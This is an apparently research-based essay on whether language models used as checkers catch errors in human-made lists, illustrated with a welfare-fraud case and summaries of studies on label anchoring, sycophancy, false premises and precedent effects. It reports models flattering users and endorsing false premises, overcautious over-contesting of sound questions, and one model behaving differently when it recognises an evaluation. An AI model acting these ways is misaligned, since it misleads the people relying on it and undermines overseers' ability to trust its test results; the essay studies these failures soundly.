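Ravideshik and Kejriwal's label-flip test avoids some of these problems. They took 100 pairs of records at a time, kept all the evidence, reversed the program's decision and asked for a new score. Under the detailed prompt, the score changed by more than two points for 53 to 64% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, 61 to 90% with GPT-4o and 83 to 99% with Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger judges were more sensitive to the label and also better at the task when they could not see the label. They call this the "frontier model paradox".

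It may not be much of a paradox that stronger judges shift their scores more. A judge that scores whether a decision is right has to change its score when someone reverses the decision. A perfect judge's score would move between roughly 0 and 10 every time, whereas a judge that approved whatever it saw would give the same high score twice. For error laundering, the worrying pairs are therefore those where the score barely moved, which made up 36 to 47% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 1 to 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. Ravideshik and Kejriwal accept that the larger shifts could mean stronger judges notice reversed decisions more reliably, and Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge whose scores agreed best with their own.

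The direction of the shift is a better sign of bias. Ravideshik and Kejriwal counted how often the score rose when the label changed to "match" and fell when it changed to "non-match". With a good judge, this should happen at most about half the time, because changing a correct "non-match" to a "match" should lower the score. The rate ranged from 17% to 80% and was mostly at or below half with the detailed prompt. All three judges had rates well above half only with the minimal prompt on EasyEA's decisions about DBpedia and YAGO, where the names are nearly identical.

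One of their examples closely resembles the Lindqvist case. Two databases each have a record called "The Fast and the Furious" with the same director, but one describes the 2001 film and the other the whole series. The alignment program correctly decided that the records did not match. A model that saw this decision rated it 3 out of 10. When the model could not see the decision, it was 8 out of 10 confident that the records matched. The model overruled a correct verdict because the names were the same, and hiding the verdict would not have helped.

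### When a model overrides what it receives

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a model judges a candidate's answer to a question and is supposed to defer to an official answer. The researchers replaced official answers with wrong ones and checked whether 13 models still marked by them.

Many models that were told to mark by the official answer did not do so. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a marker fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the official answer was replaced with a random wrong one. In one case, the official answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* had been changed to Bing Russell. The judge marked a candidate wrong for giving that answer, on the grounds that the enemy was Shere Khan. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, but the same behavior would be useful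 in a model that checks a list for mistakes.

These results are compatible with those from Infobip, although they appear to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that judges overrode the official answer mostly on questions whose answers they had learned well. When the researchers chose a replacement that matched the judge's own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The loss was also small for questions whose answers change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned reliably. This agrees with the earlier finding that models with low confidence remain susceptible to numerical anchors even when they are accurate.

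GPT-4o also went along with a wrong official answer more often when that answer was believable, as shown by its accuracy on the science questions, which fell only to 77.1%. Every judge in the study had rejected these believable answers when asked about them directly. A model can therefore accept a reasonable-looking entry presented as the official answer, even if it would reject that entry when asked directly.

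Newer models also follow instructions more closely. GPT-5 kept to the official answers almost throughout, and its score on the science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% when the replacements were random. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason at length before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version without that training fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. GPT-5 could surely have named Mowgli's enemy correctly, but it marked by the absurd answer because that was the task. If an office presents its list as the standard to work from, a model may follow the list in the same way, and a more capable model could then be a worse safeguard against errors than one that follows instructions less closely.

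Changing the prompt made the problem smaller or larger but did not remove it. An explicit instruction to rely only on the official answer reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points when the wrong answers were random, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 when they were plausible. In the 50 failures with random answers that the researchers read closely, the model always relied on its own knowledge in its written reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning seems to give that knowledge more influence, which would also explain why it made GPT-4.1 more likely to depart from the labels on the compliance messages.

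A model is likely to override a verdict when its training data contradicts the verdict, the verdict is implausible, and the instructions leave it open to question. None of these conditions holds for R. Lindqvist. The training data contains nothing about her, undeclared wages are a common reason for suspicion, and the office asked only for a reason and a priority. Evidence in the file could substitute for training data, but evidence that needs interpretation offers less protection against a wrong verdict. GPT-4.1 had the full text of every compliance message and still followed some of the wrong labels.

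### When the verdict comes from a person

In both the Infobip study and the entity alignment study, the verdict the model saw was a machine's. The compliance labels came from Llama-3-8B or a random draw, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal's prompts called the verdict a "system decision". The verdicts on a human-made list come from people, often specialists, and a model may give those more weight.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated each statement without a source and under nine invented attributions, for example to "a person", to a person from a named country, or to an AI model. Labelling the author as either a person or an AI changed average agreement by less than one percentage point compared with the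 ratings given without a source.

Nationality mattered much more than whether the statements were attributed to a person or a machine. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 6 points on average, and by 24 points on international relations. The model rated one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and at 0% when it came from a person from China, because it associated such a person with support for the Chinese government's position. Germani and Spitale varied who was said to have written a statement, not who had judged it, so the small difference they found between human and machine authors does not show that models treat human and machine verdicts alike.

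Other work has found a larger effect for experts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes tests in which models chose the better of two answers, each labelled with a supposed source. The models preferred answers labelled as coming from experts, followed by other people, AI models and unknown sources. Switching the "expert" and "unknown" labels between two answers changed how often GPT-4o picked the first one by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 for "human" and "unknown". The models seldom mentioned the labels in their written reasons, so a caseworker reading those reasons usually couldn't tell that the source had influenced the decision.

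*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) comes closest to a checker's situation, because it attached an answer to each question and varied who was said to have given it. Four models answered yes/no questions after reading that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other AI models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever its source.

On reading-comprehension questions, the tested models were wrong 10 to 12% of the time without any hint. They gave the wrong answer 16% of the time when told that nine other AI models had agreed on it, and 36.5% of the time when told that nine experts had. The corresponding figures were 15.5% and 39% for questions that need several steps of reasoning, and 38.7% and 63.9% for moral questions, where the right answer is more debatable. Friends had about as much influence as AI models, so the tested models were responding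 to expertise rather than to whether the source was human.

In a second experiment, the models read that a person and an AI model disagreed. They seldom changed the answers they had given without hints. When they did, and the person was an expert, they moved towards the expert's answer in 81 to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. If the person was a friend, they moved towards the AI model's answer more often than not. An office that shows its checker both an analyst's suspicion and another model's doubts about it may therefore find that, when the checker changes its answer, it usually sides with the analyst.

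These results suggest that experiments with machine labels understate how much a fraud team's list would influence a model. The size of the difference is uncertain. Influence grew with the number of people who agreed, so one analyst should have less influence than nine experts. The experts were also invented, gave no reasons and had no track record, and the models could answer only yes or no.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, where clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial. When the AI went second, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first.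 The system had been told to reason independently, so this is another case in which an instruction failed to keep the checker independent.

An AI can be right to agree with a doctor, and such agreement did no clear harm in this trial. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* reports that clinicians scored 3 percentage points higher when the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. A doctor who mistakes this agreement for independent confirmation will still be too confident.

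### Answering first and comparing afterwards

If telling a model to be independent is unreliable, an office can make it commit to its own answer before it sees anyone else's. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this. Eleven models marked the answers of three weaker models as right or wrong in 21 tasks covering exam questions, mathematics and open-ended conversation.

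With ordinary step-by-step marking, the judges were too generous even though they saw no earlier verdict. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% at recognising other models' wrong answers, even on questions it had answered correctly itself. Apparently, reading a finished answer makes a model more likely to agree with it, much as reading a label does.

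Lin and colleagues therefore had each judge first answer the question in a separate step, then put that answer in the marking prompt as a reference. A model's marking then matched its knowledge much more closely. Under ordinary marking, the correlation between answering a question correctly and marking an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, controlling for whether the answer under review was right. With the model's own answer as a reference, the correlation was above 0.5 in 22 of them.

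Tying a judge's verdict more closely to its own knowledge helps only if that knowledge is good. On MMLU Pro, answering first beat ordinary marking only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary by dataset. Below it, answering first makes marking worse, because a judge that gets the question wrong will reject a right answer that doesn't match its own. A model that marks faithfully by any reference it receives, as GPT-5 did in the experiments with false official answers, might apply its own wrong answers just as faithfully.

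Before relying on this method, an office should therefore measure how accurate its model is when it can't see the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the compliance messages was 49% under that condition, so answering first would have made it more independent of Llama-3-8B but not a good checker. On such material, the model will challenge many correct entries, and the people reviewing its challenges may stop reading them after too many false alarms.

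Like any blind check, having the model answer before it sees the earlier verdict doesn't protect against misleading evidence that the list's makers also saw, such as the wage in Lindqvist's row.

Part of the remedy is to allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Bajaj and Tiganj's models had to answer yes or no, and Lin and colleagues' judges had to choose between right and wrong, so a model with too little information still had to choose one of the two. The welfare office could ask more specifically which item in the file proves that the person on the payroll is the claimant, and permit the answer "the file does not show this". No such item existed for Lindqvist, and a caseworker who read that answer would have had a reason to look up the identity numbers.

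## Whether models challenge false premises when they verify, rank or enrich

The welfare office asked its model for a reason and a priority for R. Lindqvist's entry, but never asked whether she belonged on the list. Its request amounts to "Summarise the case against this claimant", and a model can do that competently without considering whether the wages were hers. If the office had asked "Is this entry correct?", the model could have answered no, or that it couldn't tell from the file.

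So a model might catch an error under one instruction and let it through under another. An office that asks for summaries and believes the model is also checking for errors would then get much less checking than the model could provide.

### A false statement inside another request

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), by researchers at the University of Washington and five other institutions, compared the two kinds of instruction directly. The researchers took 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba) from a multilingual version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They turned each question and its four options into one true statement and three false ones, for a total of 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones. A question about Beijing, for example, can produce the false statement that Beijing is the capital of Japan.

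In one prompt, the user asked only whether the statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources on the statement. In a third, a professor asked for academic papers about it. These last two requests resemble enriching, because the user wants material built on a statement and has not asked whether it is true. Some versions also gave the source of the statement, which was a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet for the student, and their own research, a colleague, a friend or the internet for the professor. Seven models answered the prompts: GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

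The models generally objected to false statements less often in these requests than when asked directly, though the drop varied a lot between models and was small for the two Qwen models. Over all models and languages, 65.3% of the responses to the student and the professor contained some objection. In every language, the models objected less often to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to the same statement attributed to a friend, and a fraud team's official list is surely more like a textbook than a friend.

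The 65.3% could understate how often the models corrected an error. The researchers counted only phrases that commented on the statement, such as "this is a misconception", because their annotators could not reliably judge whether technical content contradicted it. A response that gave the right fact without such a comment would count as containing no objection. For a list of private people, though, the figure is more likely to be too high, because the models had learned a good deal in training about the textbook subjects tested, while no model has learned anything about Lindqvist.

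### Objections that readers miss

Many of the objections were also easy to overlook. *Pushback in a Haystack* distinguishes explicit refutation ("is false") from indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"). Typically, fewer than half of the responses that objected contained an explicit refutation, and in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba most contained only indirect pushback.

The models also mixed objections with praise or agreement in 29.4% of all responses to the student and the professor, or about 45% of the responses that objected. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its responses. The agreement usually came first. Responses averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

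To test whether readers notice, the researchers recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. For each of five false statements, participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, read a model's response to the student's request, wrote down three search terms they would use, and rated the statement again. Depending on the participant's group, all five responses refuted the statements explicitly, objected only indirectly, agreed first and then objected indirectly, or only agreed.

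Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. After it, English speakers rated false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect objections. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect objection significantly changed ratings. This may be a real difference in how people read criticism, but it could easily be chance, because dividing 300 people among three languages and four kinds of response leaves about 25 in each group.

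These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a welfare office, because the statements were difficult, the participants had no stake in them, and a caseworker reads a few sentences about a subject she knows. But the participants were looking for search terms, much as a caseworker looks for a reason and a priority, and people looking for one thing tend to miss another. If the model had written that Lindqvist's case was strong, that 14 months was a notable period, and that the office might wish to confirm some identity details, a tester searching the text for objections could have counted the error as caught, even though the caseworker might still have stopped the payments.

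An office can reduce this risk by putting objections in a separate field, with a fixed set of answers that a program can sort, instead of in the summary. This also makes the correction rate easier to measure, since nobody has to decide whether a phrase like "might wish to confirm" counts as a flag.

### What sycophancy tests measure

Researchers have built many tests of sycophancy, but they use the word for several behaviours, some more relevant to lists than others. The most relevant tests put a false premise into a question and record whether the model answers as if it were true. *IRB* (2026), an automatically generated set of factual questions, creates false premises by changing an entity in a question, such as a person. Lindqvist's row contains the same kind of mistake because it gives real wages for the wrong person.

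On *IRB*'s questions with valid premises, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored within four percentage points of each other in three of four groups. In the remaining group, GPT-5 led by 87.9 to 68.9%. The gap was mostly much wider on questions with false premises. GPT-5 scored between 36.5 and 85.2%, while GPT-4.1 scored between 0 and 3.4% in three of the groups and 100% in the fourth, which seems to have held very few of these questions. An office that compared the two models only on questions with valid premises would have badly underestimated GPT-5's advantage on most false premises.

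Testing a checker only on correct material can be just as misleading. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model refused only 0.7% of 150 questions that had answers, which looks like good judgment. But on 110 questions with false premises, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist, it made up an answer 69.1% of the time. Three comparable small models did so between 7% and 26% of the time, so small size alone doesn't explain the high rate.

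For ranking, the nearest equivalent is *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flawed premises in requests for recommendations. Some of its 4,623 flawed premises contradict the user's own history, some assume preferences for which the history gives too little evidence, and others depend on a field missing from the database. The welfare office's request had this last flaw, because ranking claimants by undeclared wages assumes that the wages are theirs, and the list had no identity numbers to confirm it.

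Other tests add a confident wrong answer to a sound question. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from an expert in the field. On a medical question, for example, an experienced physician said they were confident in a wrong option. This is close to showing a checker an earlier verdict backed by an expert. GPT-5 adopted the expert's wrong answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the very small Qwen 2.5-1.5B 94%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%, mostly because it switched from correct answers to the expert's wrong ones.

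*SycEval*, by Fanous and colleagues, asks models mathematical and medical questions, then disputes their answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, from plain disagreement to appeals to authority, then arguments, then citations. Giving up a correct answer counts as *regressive* sycophancy, while replacing a wrong answer with the right one counts as *progressive* sycophancy, which users would hardly consider a fault. According to Celebi and colleagues' summary of the original results, models yielded in about 58% of cases, and most of the shifts were progressive.

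This behaviour would arise in an office only if someone argued with the checker. Suppose the model had flagged Lindqvist's row and the analyst had replied that he was sure it was her. If the model had then withdrawn the flag, it would have restored the error, and the record would show a dispute that the analyst had won. The inspectors in the Mayfield case gave a similar warning, that a colleague might talk a fingerprint verifier into agreeing. Because a model may also change its answer for other reasons, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each disputed conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line.

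*ELEPHANT*, by Cheng and colleagues, measures social flattery, a model's tendency to protect the user's self-image. It mostly uses requests for personal advice, including posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The part relevant to lists scores whether a response accepts or challenges the assumptions in the user's account, and includes 3,777 statements loaded with assumptions for that purpose. Whether a model tells users that their feelings are valid has little to do with fraud lists.

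### Whether newer models challenge more

On most tests, newer and more capable models accept fewer false claims. GPT-5 does far better than GPT-4 in *PARROT* and clearly better than GPT-4.1 in *IRB*. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) counted how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic and found rates from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. The rate fell strongly as general capability rose. Some simple tests are now too easy to be informative. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested recent models with basic probes for false premises and for retreat under pushback, 22 of 24 results were zero.

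Harder tests still find many failures. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy in multi-turn conversations from 1 (a pass) to 4 (the most severe failure). It tested models with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt asking for a factual approach. Each model had 390 sycophancy samples, except Claude Fable 5.1, which had 386.

| Model | Failures, ordinary prompt | Most severe failures, ordinary prompt | Failures, factual prompt |
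|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 54% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-6-Astra failed half as often as GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from the same company. The prompt also made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash with the factual prompt did far better than GPT-6-Astra with the ordinary one. An office that wants its model to endorse fewer false claims may therefore gain more from changing its prompt than from buying a newer model, although the factual prompt also had a drawback.

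Progress has not been steady either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that mean sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was small by the usual statistical standards, but generation 3.0 did no better than 2.0. An office that upgrades its checker should test the new version rather than assume it is at least as good.

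AI companies publish their own results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but the model still usually adopted the user's suggestion when Shapira and colleagues mixed wrong suggestions with right ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 80.0% on false premises, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview improved more on a test of whether it invents input that it never received, scoring 93.8% against a previous best of 80.8%.

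A company's figures may also overstate a model's performance if the model recognises when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. The inspection suggested that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema notes that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models object more readily during tests, a checker will catch fewer errors in daily use than its scores suggest.

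Even a real improvement on these tests might not carry over to lists, because most of the tests measure whether a model resists a mistaken user. GPT-5 resists very well, yet it graded answers against absurd official references when Lee and colleagues told it to. Likewise, a model told to write a reason for each case in a list may pass an error through by following the instruction, even if it isn't sycophantic.

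### Where the habit comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In *instruction tuning*, it learns from examples of prompts paired with good responses. In *preference training*, people compare pairs of responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer.

The early explanation for sycophancy, set out by Sharma and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), was that people prefer to be agreed with. According to Celebi and colleagues' summary, Sharma's team analysed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised a response's chance of being preferred by about 6%. Training a model harder on such preferences amplified the effect. This became the standard account, but few researchers checked how sycophantic models already were before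 preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made that check in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (3 to 8 billion parameters), because their developers had released a copy from every stage of training, which the large companies do not do. They ran three tests on each copy: *SycEval*, *ELEPHANT*, and an older test by Perez and colleagues of whether a model echoes the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology.

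Before preference training, the instruction-tuned models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. SmolLM3's rate of giving up correct answers in *SycEval*, for example, was 65.9% after pre-training, 53.4% after instruction tuning and 48.0% after preference training. On *ELEPHANT*, sycophancy rose mostly during instruction tuning. Tülu 3's score went from 47.5% to 74.5% at that stage and hardly changed afterwards.

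Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers. Strengthening or weakening it made the models more or less sycophantic. They measured how strongly each training dataset activated this pattern. Instruction data and preference data activated it about equally in two of the three model families, but there was far more instruction data, and for every model the four datasets that activated it most strongly were instruction datasets. Yang and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence, because a dataset can activate a pattern without having caused it.

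The finding weakens the early explanation but does not rule it out. Models of this size provide only limited evidence about those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose preference training may be much heavier. Human preferences could also enter through instruction tuning, because developers often use example responses written by existing chatbots, which have usually been through preference training. One of the largest late increases came from a final stage that rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, after which OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Preference training had raised it only from 79.6% to 81.8%.

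The importance of instruction tuning suggests that models could accept false list entries for a reason other than flattery. When training examples include a request to summarise a document or write up a case, the good response is nearly always a summary or a write-up. Few examples would show a model stopping to say that the case concerns the wrong person, so a model could learn that such requests come with sound material. Nobody has tested this explanation on lists, but if it is right, making a model less sycophantic would not be enough to make it question an entry.

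### Models that dispute correct entries

A model told to challenge false premises may also challenge sound questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this instruction on a small Llama model, using questions from CREPE, a collection in which some questions rest on false assumptions. Under a standard prompt, the model explicitly contested none of the false premises. When told to challenge them, it contested 74%, but it also contested 57% of the sound questions. For instance, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. A Qwen model given the same instruction contested 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so it was not distinguishing between them.

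The instruction made the models object more often but didn't make them better at telling false premises from true ones. On the welfare office's list of 1,000, a checker with the Llama model's rates would flag 37 of the 50 wrong entries and about 542 of the 950 correct ones. The office would have to investigate nearly 580 cases, and only about one in 16 would be wrong. Of the 421 entries the checker confirmed, 13 would be wrong, or 3.1%. The checker that relied on the analysts' verdicts left the same share of errors among the entries it confirmed, and it raised only 39 flags.

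A model can also object but misidentify the error. In the same study, the Llama model gave a valid correction for 47% of the questions with false premises, and the Qwen model for 61%. A checker might dispute Lindqvist's row because the wages covered 13 months, not 14. The office would count that as a successful flag, correct the number and keep the wrong woman on the list.

Using the challenging prompt only on selected questions works better than using it on all of them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* selected the questions with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When the probe selected 35% of questions, the Llama model contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. When the same number were selected at random, it contested 26% of false premises and 20% of sound questions. At the probe's rates, about one flag in seven on the office's list would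 be justified, which is still poor, and the model would miss 29 of the 50 wrong entries. An office that uses a commercial model also usually can't read the internal activity that a probe needs.

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested a much simpler remedy from earlier work, which was to begin each response with "Wait a minute", or a translation, and let the model continue from there. This fits the behavior of the Qwen models, which objected most consistently and used the word "wait" in over 95% of their written reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 500 requests per model and language, the added opening increased objections to false statements. In English, some models objected about as often as when asked directly whether the statement was true. The responses also contained less praise and hedging, though these did not always disappear. Some of the increase in objections to false statements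 came with more objections to true ones.

The same trade-off appears in tests of social sycophancy. The factual prompt in *FIGS* sharply reduced sycophancy, but every model then failed more often on a separate set of 110 conversations that test *calibrated validation*, where some support for the user is appropriate. GPT-5.6-Sol's failures rose from 0.9% to 25.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. Anthropic reports a mild form of this in Claude Sonnet 5, which was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) gives the general lesson in its title, and the full title adds that weak checking of presuppositions makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

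Improving a checker therefore means giving it better information as well as adjusting how readily it objects. A model with access to the identity register could compare two numbers and challenge Lindqvist's row without challenging hundreds of others, whereas a model without it can only be made more or less likely to challenge every row.

### When a model should take the user's word

Much of what users tell a model is true, and the user is often the only source for it. If a caseworker writes that a claimant moved house in March and asks for a letter about it, a model that demanded proof would not be useful. But it is hard to tell this reasonable deference from sycophancy when both produce the same sentence.

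*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic: the user has expressed a belief, preference or assumption, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less sound, for example by dropping a needed caveat or leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. A model that changes its answer because the user supplied good evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third. The rule also covers what the paper calls *premise endorsement*, in which a model builds on a flawed assumption without stating agreement with it. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 examples so far.

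Under this rule, the model at the welfare office probably was sycophantic. The list assumed that the wages were Lindqvist's, the model treated them as hers, and the reason it gave didn't mention that nothing in the file connected her to the warehouse. Under the stricter definition in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the same model was only uninformed. An office using the stricter definition would have to find out what the model knew, whereas under Li and colleagues' rule it can read the file and the response and check whether the response is more certain than the file justifies.

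A rational checker would also defer to a reliable source, as in the example of the thin file in the welfare office. But Yang and colleagues cite work by Atwell and colleagues, who compared models with an ideal reasoner and concluded that rational updating alone does not explain the models' sycophancy. *Pushback in a Haystack* also suggests this, because the words "Is this true?" changed how often models objected to a statement without adding any evidence about it.

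A model can accept a user's facts for a task without vouching for them. *RPCBench* treats a conditional answer as one acceptable response to a flawed premise, alongside repairing the premise, asking for clarification and refusing. For Lindqvist, such an answer would be: "If the payroll record belongs to this claimant, she has 14 months of undeclared wages. The file contains no identity number that would confirm it." This completes the task without disputing anything the model can't judge. But indirect objections had little effect on readers in the Prolific study, so the second sentence should come before the priority score, where the caseworker will read it first.

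## How wrong past decisions spread to new cases

Suppose the welfare office closes R. Lindqvist's case as fraud and saves it in a database of past cases. A year later the office receives a file on a claimant whose name and date of birth match those of someone on a hotel's payroll. The office's software finds the most similar past cases and puts them, with their decisions, into the model's prompt. The prompt shows that the office found fraud on the same kind of evidence, so the model labels the new case fraud too. The software then saves that verdict as another past case. The next claimant with a matching name will face two earlier findings of fraud, the second of which was made only because of the first.

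In this way an error can reach people who were never on the original list. The model is now swayed by a verdict on somebody else's case, whereas in the experiments with visible scores and labels the verdict was on the case it was checking. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general loop in which a model's decisions determine what goes into the store and the store shapes its later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

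### Changing the decisions and the facts separately

A past case could influence a model through its facts or through its recorded decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these influences separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave a model a written policy, a new refund request or insurance claim, and three past cases. They kept the new case fixed and changed either the decisions or the facts in the past cases.

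One researcher paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. The researcher's team kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four tries and denied in the rest. Each request came with six near-copies that differed in a few details. Under the rules, three of the copies should be approved and three denied. A second set had 34 requests to six invented organisations.

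One customer asks Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the online co-op mode advertised on the shop page. Steam promises refunds within 14 days of purchase for games played under two hours, and decides other requests at its discretion. The customers in the three past cases made the same complaint, but each request had a flaw. One was for in-game currency, which the rules exclude, another came from a customer with an anti-cheat ban, and the third was for a game owned for 200 days and played for 120 hours.

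Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the new request in 1 of 6 tries. When it was shown three past cases marked DENY, it approved the request in 0 of 6. When the researchers changed those three decisions to APPROVE, it approved the request in 6 of 6 and gave "similar past cases" as a reason, even though it had the rules and facts needed to tell that the three approvals were wrong.

On the invented policies, switching the past decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 53.7 percentage points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the public policies, the increase was 41.7 points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for Luna. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but Luna decided 45 of the public ones the same way in all six tries without past cases. On those 45, the switch still moved its approval rate by 27.2 points.

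The facts pointed the other way. DeepSeek's approval rate on the public policies was 55.1% when it saw no past cases.

| Past cases shown | Marked APPROVE | No decision shown | Marked DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve approval | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deserve denial | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

When past cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved a request 26.2 points less often next to deserving cases than next to undeserving ones, and Luna 21.0 points less often. A customer who played for three hours may look worse beside three who played for less than two. The model may be working out what the request lacks, or strong cases may raise its standard. Yao and colleagues could not tell which. The gap was about as large on requests that human judges would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3), so the model was not merely correcting itself.

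The table also shows why wrong past decisions are so harmful. The effect of a past decision and the effect of the facts partly cancel when the decision is right, but add up when it is wrong, which produces the two extreme figures, 73.6% and 5.6%. If fraud files work the same way, a weak case wrongly recorded as fraud would hurt a new suspect in two ways, because the recorded verdict would suggest guilt and the new file would look strong by comparison.

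### Where past decisions matter less

Past decisions influenced DeepSeek mainly when the past cases were near-copies of the request. Switching the decisions on those near-copies moved approval by 42.7 points. In a separate run, DeepSeek saw past cases written for a different request under the same policy, and switching their decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points, which could be chance. The facts still moved approval by 22.3 points in that run. Wrong decisions should therefore spread mostly among files that closely resemble one another, such as those of people whom an analyst matched to a payroll by name.

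Past decisions also seem to matter less when the answer is clear. On 72 requests outside the selected close calls, switching the past decisions moved approval by 4.0 points. But the past cases in that test came from other requests, so the test doesn't show what effect near-copies would have.

Another test used 24 requests that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly decided ones and 81.2% with wrongly decided ones. The wrong decisions seem to have cancelled the benefit of examples without making DeepSeek less accurate than it was with none, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

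### Re-deciding the stored cases

Yao and colleagues also tested a repair. They built a store of 468 past cases for the invented policies and flipped up to half of the recorded decisions. For each of the 34 close calls, a keyword search picked three past cases. Before DeepSeek saw them, a model did a blind check of each one, deciding it again from its facts alone, and the new decision replaced the stored one. The researchers tried this with DeepSeek and with Claude Haiku 5.5, each in a thorough version and a cheaper one.

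The researchers had planned to count the repair a success if it removed at least 70% of the shift that wrong decisions caused when they made up a quarter of the store. It removed an estimated 31 to 50%, with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. This measure also counted new mistakes by the model that re-decided the cases. The researchers therefore added an unplanned second measure, which counted only movement toward the flipped decisions, in percentage points.

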